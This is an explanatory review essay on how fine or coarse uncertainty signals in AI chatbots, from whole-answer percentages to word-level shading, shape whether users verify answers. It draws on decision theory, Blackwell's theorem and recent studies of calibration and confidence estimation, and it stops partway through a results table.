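# How the Granularity of an AI Model's Uncertainty Signal Affects Whether People Check Its Answers

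## What an uncertainty signal shows and how checking is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, write equally fluently whether they are right or wrong. A user can look a claim up, ask an expert or open the sources that the chatbot links to. This takes time, and hardly anyone does it for every sentence, so users have to decide what to check. Designers can help by adding an uncertainty signal, which is any number, phrase or mark that indicates how likely the model's output is to be wrong. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users about such signals, and several described them as a way to decide where to put their effort. One said that a confidence rating could help determine "how much research I should put in myself."

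An uncertainty signal can apply to a whole answer or a single word, and it can have two levels or a hundred. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether these differences change what people check, as opposed to what they believe or how much they like the chatbot.

### One answer, five displays

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about Velotrane, a medicine invented for this example. The chatbot makes three claims: regulators approved it in 2011, the usual adult dose is 40 mg a day, and the most common side effect is a dry cough. The year and the side effect are right, but the dose should be 20 mg a day.

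| Display | What the user sees | Unit | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes" under every answer | Whole answer | One |
| Whole-answer percentage | "Confidence: 44%" | Whole answer | About a hundred |
| Verbal hedge | "I'm not certain, but" before the answer | Whole answer | A few, with blurred borders |
| Step-level scores | Approval year 95%, dose 55%, side effect 85% | Each claim | About a hundred |
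| Word-level shading | "40" in dark red, "dry" in pale red, the rest plain | Each word | As many as the eye can tell apart |

The disclaimer is the same under right and wrong answers, so it can remind people to check but can't show them what to check. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a fixed disclaimer of this kind, beginning "Remember to verify this information", and warned that people may learn to ignore it over time. The percentage and the hedge can distinguish this answer from safer ones, but the user still has three claims to look up. Only the step-level scores and the shading single out the dose.

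The 44% is also ambiguous. It is the product of the three claim scores (0.95 × 0.55 × 0.85), which is the chance that all three claims are right if their errors are independent. A designer could instead show the average of the scores, 78%, which is the expected share of claims that are right. Both are legitimate summaries, but the user cannot tell which one is on the screen. Warren and colleagues found both readings among their interviewees. Others took the percentage to be the share of the answer that came from the cited source, and several people switched between readings within a single interview.

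### Two meanings of "coarse" and "fine"

People call a signal coarse or fine in two senses. Granularity is the size of the unit that a signal refers to, from the whole answer down to a single word. Resolution is the number of levels that the signal can take. (Forecasters use "resolution" for something else, namely how informative a forecast is as opposed to how well calibrated, a distinction that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) traces back to the 1980s.)

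Granularity and resolution can vary independently. Bo and colleagues marked single words in just two shades, red for "uncertain" and pink for "slightly uncertain". Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, also marked single words, but used a continuous scale of red and showed an exact figure when the user hovered over a word. Both displays have the finest granularity available, but their resolution differs greatly.

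Researchers often change several things at once. Villavicencio and colleagues ran the only randomized experiment that compares how three unit sizes affect actual checking. Their output-level signal, which covered the whole answer, was a red bar; their relation-level signal, which covered each step, was a diagram of linked boxes; and their token-level signal, which covered each word or word fragment the model produces at a time, was a heat map. The model stated its own confidence for the answer and the steps, while the heat map used the probability of each token. They argue that each unit size needs its own method and picture, and that forcing one format on all three would produce displays nobody would use. This is a fair argument for realism, but a difference between their groups could still come from the unit size, the picture or the scoring.

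Resolution is confused with format in a similar way. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues compared a "high" or "low" confidence label with a percentage. The only percentages anyone saw were 85% and 30%, so the percentage display had two levels in practice, like the label.

### Calibration and discrimination

An uncertainty signal can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes the difference as one between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are errors.

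Suppose a chatbot gives four answers, two of them right. If it prints 50% beside all four, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are right, but the scores don't help a user choose which to check. If it instead prints 90% beside the two right answers and 80% beside the two wrong ones, its discrimination is perfect, because every right answer scores above every wrong one. Its calibration is poor, though, because none of the answers marked 80% is right. A user who checks every answer marked below 70% would check all four in the first case and none in the second.

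The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The chatbot that prints 50% on every answer scores 0.5, and the one that prints 90% on right answers and 80% on wrong ones scores 1.

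Discrimination matters more than calibration for deciding what to check, because a user with time for only one look-up needs to know which answer is most likely to be wrong. Calibration matters for deciding whether to look anything up.

### Agreement, reliance and accuracy

Most experiments compare people's final answers with the model's. Agreement is the share of cases in which they match. Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Agreement by itself is neither good nor bad, as an invented example shows. A group answers 100 yes/no questions with help from a model that is right on 50 of them, first without an uncertainty signal and then with one.

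| | No signal | With signal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a right answer | 40 | 45 |
| Reject a right answer (under-reliance) | 10 | 5 |
| Accept a wrong answer (over-reliance) | 25 | 30 |
| Reject a wrong answer | 25 | 20 |
| Agreement | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 65% | 65% |

Agreement rises by ten points while accuracy stays flat, because the signal made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. In general, let *r* be the share of questions on which the model is right, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which people accept its right and its wrong answers. On yes/no questions, agreement is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*, and accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*). Accepting more wrong answers raises agreement and lowers accuracy, so a signal improves decisions only if the gain on right answers outweighs the loss on wrong ones.

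These measures suit questions with one short answer. The Velotrane reply has three claims, and a sensible user might accept the year but reject the dose. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people can rely on an LLM's output at the level of a word, a sentence or a topic, and that a single accept-or-reject score does not capture this. This is a problem for research on granularity, because a fine-grained signal is meant to let people treat the parts of an answer differently.

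### Recording whether people check

External verification means checking an answer against something outside it, such as a linked source or a web search. Agreement with the model doesn't reliably show whether someone checked. Of two people who accept the 40 mg dose, one may have opened the patient leaflet and misread it while the other did nothing. Checking can also lead to agreement, as when someone looks up the approval year and finds it confirmed. Villavicencio and colleagues measured both checking and agreement and found that one can change without the other.

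Trust is no better as a substitute. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, treating trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They conclude that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human teaching staff more than AI but relied on AI more.

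Estimates of how often people check AI answers depend heavily on how checking is measured. When asked directly, nearly everyone says they check. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who use AI chatbots at least monthly, and 947 reported verifying some of the time, 39 never and 14 always. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of students who used an LLM reported at least one way of verifying its output, depending on the assignment. But the listed methods included thinking the output through and running tests on it. Use of web search, the only clearly external method, ranged from 32.5% for database assignments to 56% for interface design. Results also vary widely between surveys. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said that they always verify, compared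 with 1.4% in the survey by Warren and colleagues. Differences in wording and participants probably explain much of that gap.

Rates of checking are lower when measured from logs of behaviour. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded their mouse movements. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with participants hovering over about 22% of references and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample was small, and mouse recordings can't show whether someone read a source's name without moving the mouse.

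Villavicencio and colleagues both logged checking and asked participants to report it. In the group that saw no uncertainty signal, participants clicked a link on about 56% of questions, and they named links as a basis for their answer about as often (54% when the model was right, 48% when it was wrong). Participants reported searching on 48% to 57% of questions, but the log recorded a search on only 34%. The log presumably covered only the search panel inside the study page, so it would have missed searches in other browser tabs. Some people may also have overstated how much they checked. The logged rate is therefore closer to a lower bound on checking, and the self-reported rate is closer to an upper bound.

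Transcripts of real conversations are another source of data, with the advantage that users are not performing for a researcher. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for evidence, asked for confirmation, or disputed the answer. But a question such as "Are you sure?" goes back to the same model, so it does not count as external verification. The transcripts also do not record clicks on sources or browsing elsewhere.

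### Advice first or answer first

Most experiments on AI advice borrow their design from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and then makes the decision. In the one-step version, the participant sees the question and the model's answer together and then decides. In the two-step version, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes as the classic form, the participant first answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer.

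The first answer matters because agreement cannot separate reliance from shared opinion. A person who already believed that the dose was 40 mg has not relied on the model by repeating it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final answer is the model's, given that the model's answer differs from the human one. Four outcomes remain once researchers set aside the cases where the two match, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lays out:

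| First answer | Model's advice | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the model |

"Over-reliance" can thus mean either giving a final answer that matches the model's wrong answer (the wide sense) or giving up a right answer for the model's wrong one (the narrow sense). Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used the wide sense and ten the narrow one, so rates from different papers are often not comparable.

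Asking people to answer before they see the system's output also changes their behaviour. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two versions directly with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays with help from an image-recognition system. When the system flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start marked it as present 71% of the time, against 65% for those who had to answer first. On findings where experts seldom disagree, answering first lowered accuracy slightly when the system was right (94% against 96%) and raised it when the system was wrong (66% against 62%). Radiologists who answered first later revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, which amounted to 5% of the cases in which they and the system differed.

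The study is small, and its system was not a language model. Even so, the two-step version has since become the norm. It was used in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Bo and colleagues make the main argument for it: paid online participants have no stake in the task, so showing them the advice immediately can make over-reliance artificially high. They liken the two-step version to a student trying a problem before consulting ChatGPT. But many people ask the chatbot first, and the one-step version is more realistic for them.

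Villavicencio and colleagues used the one-step version, with eight yes/no medical questions per person. Their agreement figures include people who would have given the model's answer without help. Random assignment should spread these people evenly across the groups, so a difference between two displays can still be informative, but the level of over-reliance within any one group is harder to interpret.

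## What theory predicts about finer signals and checking

In the simplest theory of checking, a user weighs the effort of a check against the loss it is expected to prevent. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the effort of checking it, in the same units as *L*. The user should check when *pL* > *c*, or equivalently when *p* is above the threshold *c*/*L*. An uncertainty signal affects this decision by changing the user's estimate of *p*. The rule assumes that a check always exposes an error. If it exposes only a share *q* of errors, the condition becomes *qpL* > *c*, and fewer checks are worth making.

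### A worked example

Suppose an answer contains five claims, and the user loses 0.4 by checking a claim and 10 by acting on a wrong one. Checking a claim is then worthwhile if its error risk is above 4%. A whole-answer signal implies a 6% risk for every claim. A step-level signal gives one claim a risk of 26% and the other four a risk of 1% each, which also averages 6%. The last row of the table shows what happens if the step-level signal swaps the risks of two claims, giving 26% to one whose true risk is 1% and 1% to the one whose true risk is 26%.

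| Signal | Claims checked | Cost of checks | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer | 5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Step-level, flag on the risky claim | 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Step-level, flag on a safe claim | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

With an accurate step-level signal, the user makes one check instead of five and is 1.2 better off. The user now misses a few errors, because each unchecked claim still has a 1% chance of being wrong. But checking those four claims would take 1.6 in effort and prevent only 0.4 in expected losses.

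Checking less can therefore be rational, so a fall in checking does not by itself show over-reliance. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, step-level signals reduced external verification without raising agreement. Participants could have checked less because they targeted their checks well or because they trusted the display too much.

A finer signal can also increase checking. If the average risk is 3%, a user with the whole-answer signal checks nothing. If a step-level signal then shows an 11% risk for one claim and 1% for each of the others, the user checks the riskier claim and gains 0.7. So the theory doesn't predict whether finer signals increase or reduce checking.

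The value of the finer signal also depends on the stakes. If the loss from a wrong claim is 100 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 0.4% and the user should check all five claims under either signal. If the loss is 1, the threshold is 40% and no check is worthwhile. The finer signal helps only when some claims have risks above the threshold and others below it, so it adds least where checks take little effort and errors do severe harm.

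### Do people weigh costs and benefits?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people that tested this kind of reasoning. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall, so participants could check it with little effort by following the route with their eyes.

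On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted route reduced over-reliance. On the smallest (10 by 10), it made no difference, which fits the theory because people could easily solve those mazes themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Writing the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") made it harder to follow, and over-reliance was about as high as with no route. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of one cent.

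These results support the idea that people check more when checking takes less effort or errors have worse consequences. But the routes always exposed the AI's mistakes, which real explanations often fail to do, and the stakes were tiny. The researchers also inferred checking from agreement with wrong suggestions rather than observing it. And a highlighted route lowers *c* by displaying the error itself, whereas an uncertainty signal only indicates where an error may be, so the user still has to check. The maze results are therefore better evidence for making sources easy to consult than for making signals finer.

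LLM users' reports of their own habits in a more recent study, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, are consistent with this. About half of the participants said they check selectively, and 11% said they never check. One described weighing the impact of a wrong answer, their own ability to judge it and how illogical it seemed, which is close to the cost-benefit rule. Another relied on "gut instinct" when an answer seemed strange. If users estimate *p* by feel, they will often miss fluent errors, and a good uncertainty signal could help.

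### Where the checks land

How many claims users check matters less than whether they check the ones that contain errors. In the worked example, two users check at the same rate, one claim out of five, but the one who picks the 26% claim gains 2.2 and the one who picks a 1% claim loses 0.3.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* makes a similar distinction for decisions to accept advice. It uses three scores:

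- *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's own answer and the AI's answer in each case.
- *R*ᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real participants did, but always in the most suitable cases.
- *B* is the participants' actual score.

The reliance loss, *R* − *R*ᵐ, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss, *R*ᵐ − *B*, comes from following it in the wrong cases. The framework divides both losses by the most an ideal user could gain by choosing between the two answers case by case instead of always following whichever is better overall.

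In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Reanalyzing the data this way confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another 2021 experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, asking people to answer before they saw the AI's advice lowered the reliance loss but slightly raised the discrimination loss. The main estimates of the ideal scores are probably too high because they assume the experiment's data are fully representative, which could inflate the discrimination loss. The conclusions held up under a more conservative method.

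Both experiments predate today's chatbots, but newer work finds the same problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked at its results, but did not gather the evidence needed to reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates how best to divide fact-checking between people and an AI. Its best policy lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. Nearly all of the benefit came from sorting the cases this way, and showing people the predictions added a negligible amount. This suggests that a signal may be useful mainly for directing human effort to the right cases.

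Each extra check is another chance to reject something true, which the simple model leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person with limited effort available who questions an LLM and checks the details it supplies. For the same total effort, several local checks can keep both false acceptances and false rejections within set limits when one check of the whole claim cannot. But each local check has to be easy enough, because false rejections add up across checks. For example, a user who accepts an answer only if it passes five checks, each of which wrongly fails a sound step 3% of the time, will reject about 14% of sound answers. Nobody has yet measured the corresponding error rates for human reviewers.

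### Why an ideal user never loses from a finer signal

A flag on the wrong claim leaves the user in the worked example worse off than the whole-answer signal would, and even worse off than not checking at all. This seems to conflict with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that an ideal user never loses from a finer signal if they can compute the coarse signal from it.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is better than another for every possible purpose. An "experiment" here is anything that produces messages with probabilities that depend on the true state of the world, so an uncertainty signal qualifies. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, by merging messages or adding random noise. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*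 (2026) lists three equivalent conditions:

1. The coarse signal is a garbling of the fine one.
2. Every strategy that is possible with the coarse signal is also possible with the fine one.
3. Every decision-maker who updates beliefs correctly does at least as well with the fine signal, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose.

Garbling implies the other two because a user with the five step-level scores can average them, get 6%, and then act exactly as they would have with the whole-answer signal. The converse is harder to prove, but *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a short proof that if the coarse signal is not a garbling of the fine one, the coarse signal is better for some decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the same ordering in terms of beliefs. The more informative signal spreads beliefs more widely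 around the same average, as the 26% and the four 1% scores are spread around 6%.

The theorem still holds when the flag can be misplaced, because an ideal user knows how often that happens. Suppose the flag lands on the risky claim with probability *h* and otherwise on one of the safe ones. A user who always takes it at face value gains 2.5*h* − 0.3 on average, which beats the whole-answer signal only if *h* is above 52%. At exactly 52%, the true risk of each unflagged claim is 4%, which is the threshold for checking. Below 52%, an ideal user checks the unflagged claims too, and so never gains less than the 1.0 available from the whole-answer signal. A user who still takes the flag at face value gains less than that, because they trust the flag more than its record justifies.

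Blackwell's theorem also doesn't rank many pairs of signals. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, for instance, nobody could compute the model's stated confidence in the whole answer from the token probabilities behind the word-level shading. So the theorem doesn't imply that the shading is at least as useful as the stated confidence, even for an ideal user.

### How real users differ from the ideal one

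Real users have limited attention. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) presents an economic model in which taking in information requires effort but ignoring it does not, as when a doctor reads only part of the published research on a drug. If users can ignore extra detail without effort, it still does no harm. That assumption is doubtful for coloured shading on the words someone is trying to read. In the worked example, the step-level signal is worth 1.2 more than the whole-answer signal. If the effort of taking in five scores outweighs that 1.2, or 0.24 per score, the user is better off with a single number. A word-level signal can have hundreds of scores.

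Users can also misread the numbers. They may merge neighbouring levels of confidence or assume that unmarked text is safe. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how they may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a user and a chatbot both learned a fact from the same web page, and pages of that kind are right 80% of the time. The user starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the fact is right. If they treat the chatbot's "80%" as independent evidence, they multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. Their estimate of the risk of error falls from 20% to 6%, although they have learned nothing new. If checking is worthwhile when that risk is above 10%, they will skip a check they should have made.

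Amin and colleagues describe the effect of AI help as the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using that information badly. When the person and the AI share little evidence, help improves decisions even for people who ignore the overlap. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI can make decisions worse. With a large overlap, the best arrangement is always for either the person or the AI to decide alone. An informative signal can therefore harm someone who double-counts the shared evidence, contrary to the usual result that extra information does no harm.

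The third departure is misplaced trust in the display, which people may use in place of checking. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), overconfident AI scores led people to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident scores led them to reject more right advice. Neither group corrected enough for the bias in the scores. Trust can also be too low. In the later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but responded too little to its predictions overall, mainly because they overrated their own information and to a lesser extent because they distrusted the AI.

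### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that people trust a prediction more when either the AI's confidence or their own is higher. They prove that, in some situations, nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even if the AI's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. The proof covers decisions with two options and two outcomes, and it applies to the choice between accepting a claim and checking it.

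In an invented example, a chatbot marks half of its claims 60% and the other half 80%, and the user feels confident about half of the claims in each group. The table gives the share of claims that are right.

| | Marked 60% | Marked 80% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feels doubtful | 30% | 80% | 55% |
| User feels confident | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| All claims | 60% | 80% | 70% |

Suppose a chatbot's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is also informative, but among claims the user feels confident about, those marked 60% are right more often than those marked 80%. This could happen if the chatbot gives low scores to specialist topics the user knows well and higher scores to popular beliefs the user shares. If a check is worthwhile when the error risk exceeds 15%, and that threshold falls between the two groups' error rates, the user should check the claims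 marked 80% and accept those marked 60%. A user who assumes that higher scores are safer would not do this.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because an ideal user would learn the pattern. For other users, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the scores separately for each level of the user's own confidence. In the example, the display would then show 30%, 80%, 90% and 80% in the four cases, and the simple rule would work again.

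Their first test used 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks, such as recognising cities and detecting sarcasm. People adjusted their confidence in line with the AI's score, whatever they had believed before. With AI help, they outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, the task where the AI's scores best fitted their own confidence. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers urged caution.

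*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports a controlled experiment by the same researchers with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise their guess after seeing the AI's confidence as a percentage. In three groups the AI's percentages were perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards people saw to make their own confidence match the AI's well or badly. When their first guess was not the best one, people in the well-matched groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than people in the badly matched group.

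That comparison mixes the effect of the AI's scores with the effect of seeing different cards. A fourth group gives a cleaner test because it saw the same cards as the badly matched group, but with scores adjusted to fit people's own confidence. The adjustment improved final guesses by only about two percentage points. It removed slightly less than half of the worst mismatch, so a better adjustment might help more. Adjusting scores this way requires knowing how confident users are before they see the score, which a chatbot normally doesn't ask.

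## How accurate the signals are for whole answers, claims and words

A finer signal is useful only if it marks the right parts of an answer. Developers mainly produce uncertainty signals by using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, asking the model how confident it is, or generating several answers and comparing them.

### Token probabilities

An LLM writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of the token it picks can serve as a confidence score. This score takes almost no extra computation and has the finest granularity, but developers need access to the probabilities. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek provide them through their programming interfaces. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious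 Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, could not get them for Llama 4 or Phi-4 through Microsoft's Azure service.

A display that shades words has to combine the scores of each word's pieces. Villavicencio and colleagues used this formula for their heat map:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(mean log-probability of the word's pieces)

Suppose a word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, with a mean of −0.341. Since exp(−0.341) is about 0.71, the word's uncertainty is about 0.29. Multiplying the three probabilities would give the probability of the whole word, 0.36, and an uncertainty of 0.64. Taking the mean stops long words from looking uncertain just because they have more pieces, but it also partly hides the middle piece's uncertainty, which is 0.5 on its own.

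The same problem is worse for larger units. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) points out that an average over a whole response can hide a short doubtful phrase, while a score based only on the least likely token may flag a rare but correct name. As a compromise, its method scores pairs of neighbouring words.

A low probability doesn't always mean that a fact is doubtful. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes doubt about which claim to make next, doubt about how to word it, and doubt about the fact itself, which is the only kind that matters for checking. Suppose that after "Regulators approved Velotrane in", a model gives "2011" a probability of 50%, "Europe" 45% and "2012" 5%. The shading formula gives "2011" an uncertainty of 0.5, although most of that uncertainty is about whether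 to mention the year or the place. Synonyms cause a similar problem. If "approved" and "authorised" are equally likely, each looks doubtful even though they mean the same thing.

Fadeeva and colleagues solve this with a second model that recognises when one sentence implies or contradicts another. They add up the probabilities of the alternatives that mean the same as the chosen word, then divide by the total for all alternatives that make the same kind of claim. For "2011" this gives 0.50/0.55, or 91%, so the uncertainty falls to 9%. On biographies written by seven models in four languages, this method found false claims better than simpler token-based scores did. The more recent *SpanUQ* (2026) scores phrases such as "the Nobel Prize" instead of single words. It argues that a single token is rarely a checkable fact and that scores on function words such as "of" carry no useful information.

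### Stated confidence

A developer without access to a chatbot's probabilities can still ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase. This works for whole answers and for separate claims or steps, but asking for a number on every word would be unwieldy.

A model's self-reported confidence depends partly on how the developer asks for it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same fixed answers under different wordings of the request, including one that asked for the probability that the answer was wrong instead of right. The scores changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a display flags everything below 80%, the wording of a prompt that users never see would therefore determine whether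 it flags some answers.

### Agreement between sampled answers

A system can also generate several answers to the same question, with some randomness, and count how often a claim recurs. If seven out of ten answers give a dose of 40 mg, that claim scores 70%. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) contrasts token-based scores with methods that compare answers by meaning, which matters because the same fact can be worded differently. Sampling suits short answers and separate claims, but it is hard to apply to single words because the samples differ in wording and order. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared sampling methods for long answers and found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences.

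Neither sampling nor token probabilities can catch every error. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by which method could detect them:

| | High token probability | Low token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | Neither method | Token probabilities |
| Different wrong answers | Sampling | Both methods |

Errors that both methods miss include widespread misconceptions that a model has memorised, and these errors may be more common in stronger models. On trivia questions, Chauhan compared the best token-based score, the best sampling score and the best score from another LLM acting as a judge. The AUROCs were between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, a small older model, but only 0.63 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Meyer and colleagues saw the same kind of error in newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the wrong answer in all three extra samples for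 two of its eight mistakes on their trivia questions, and DeepSeek Flash did so for four of its nine.

### Whole answers

In Meyer and colleagues' test of 99 trivia questions, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5. Agreement between samples did so less well, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are imprecise because the models made so few mistakes. The researchers also corrected errors in the benchmark by hand, which improved the results because right answers wrongly marked as mistakes make a model look overconfident.

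Other recent tests give more mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Newer or more accurate models are not always better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as an agent on 300 questions. It was more accurate than a much smaller open model, but its calibration error (the average gap between confidence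 and accuracy) was about twice as large, at 0.248 against 0.125.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its scores were above 90%, so showing them would do little to help users choose which answers to check. The scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 were more spread out and better calibrated.

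A model's stated confidence can be informative even on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimated its chance for each. Its estimates predicted success with an AUROC of 0.714 on the 87 conjectures that remained after an audit. The model had already left out the problems it expected to fail on, which probably made the remaining ones harder to rank.

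### Does stated confidence measure correctness?

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its readiness to stand by an answer. In the experiment, a model first answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence. It had not been told that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to say "I don't know". Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted this choice and how well it predicted whether the answer was right.

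Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted whether the model would give or withhold an answer better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token probabilities showed no such gap. A gap could also arise if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model withheld answers when its confidence fell below some threshold. To test this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's choice (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

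Stated confidence still has some use, because models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. In models that reason before answering, it also predicted correctness better than token probabilities in four of seven comparisons, perhaps because the probability of the final answer doesn't reflect uncertainty that arises during the reasoning. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when judging texts, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made decisions more consistent with their stated confidence than earlier models did. But a model can be consistent in this way without its confidence being accurate, so users could still see high confidence on wrong answers.

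### Claims and reasoning steps

The best evidence for step-level signals comes from questions that combine several facts. For example, Ishii and colleagues asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino was first to win an Academy Award. One model correctly answered Kurosawa but dated his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. To detect correct answers supported by wrong evidence, the researchers had models list each fact separately, scored each one, and used the lowest score as the warning signal. The table gives AUROCs for 1,000 questions in Japanese.

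| Model | Lowest score for any fact | Score for the answer | Score for the whole reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
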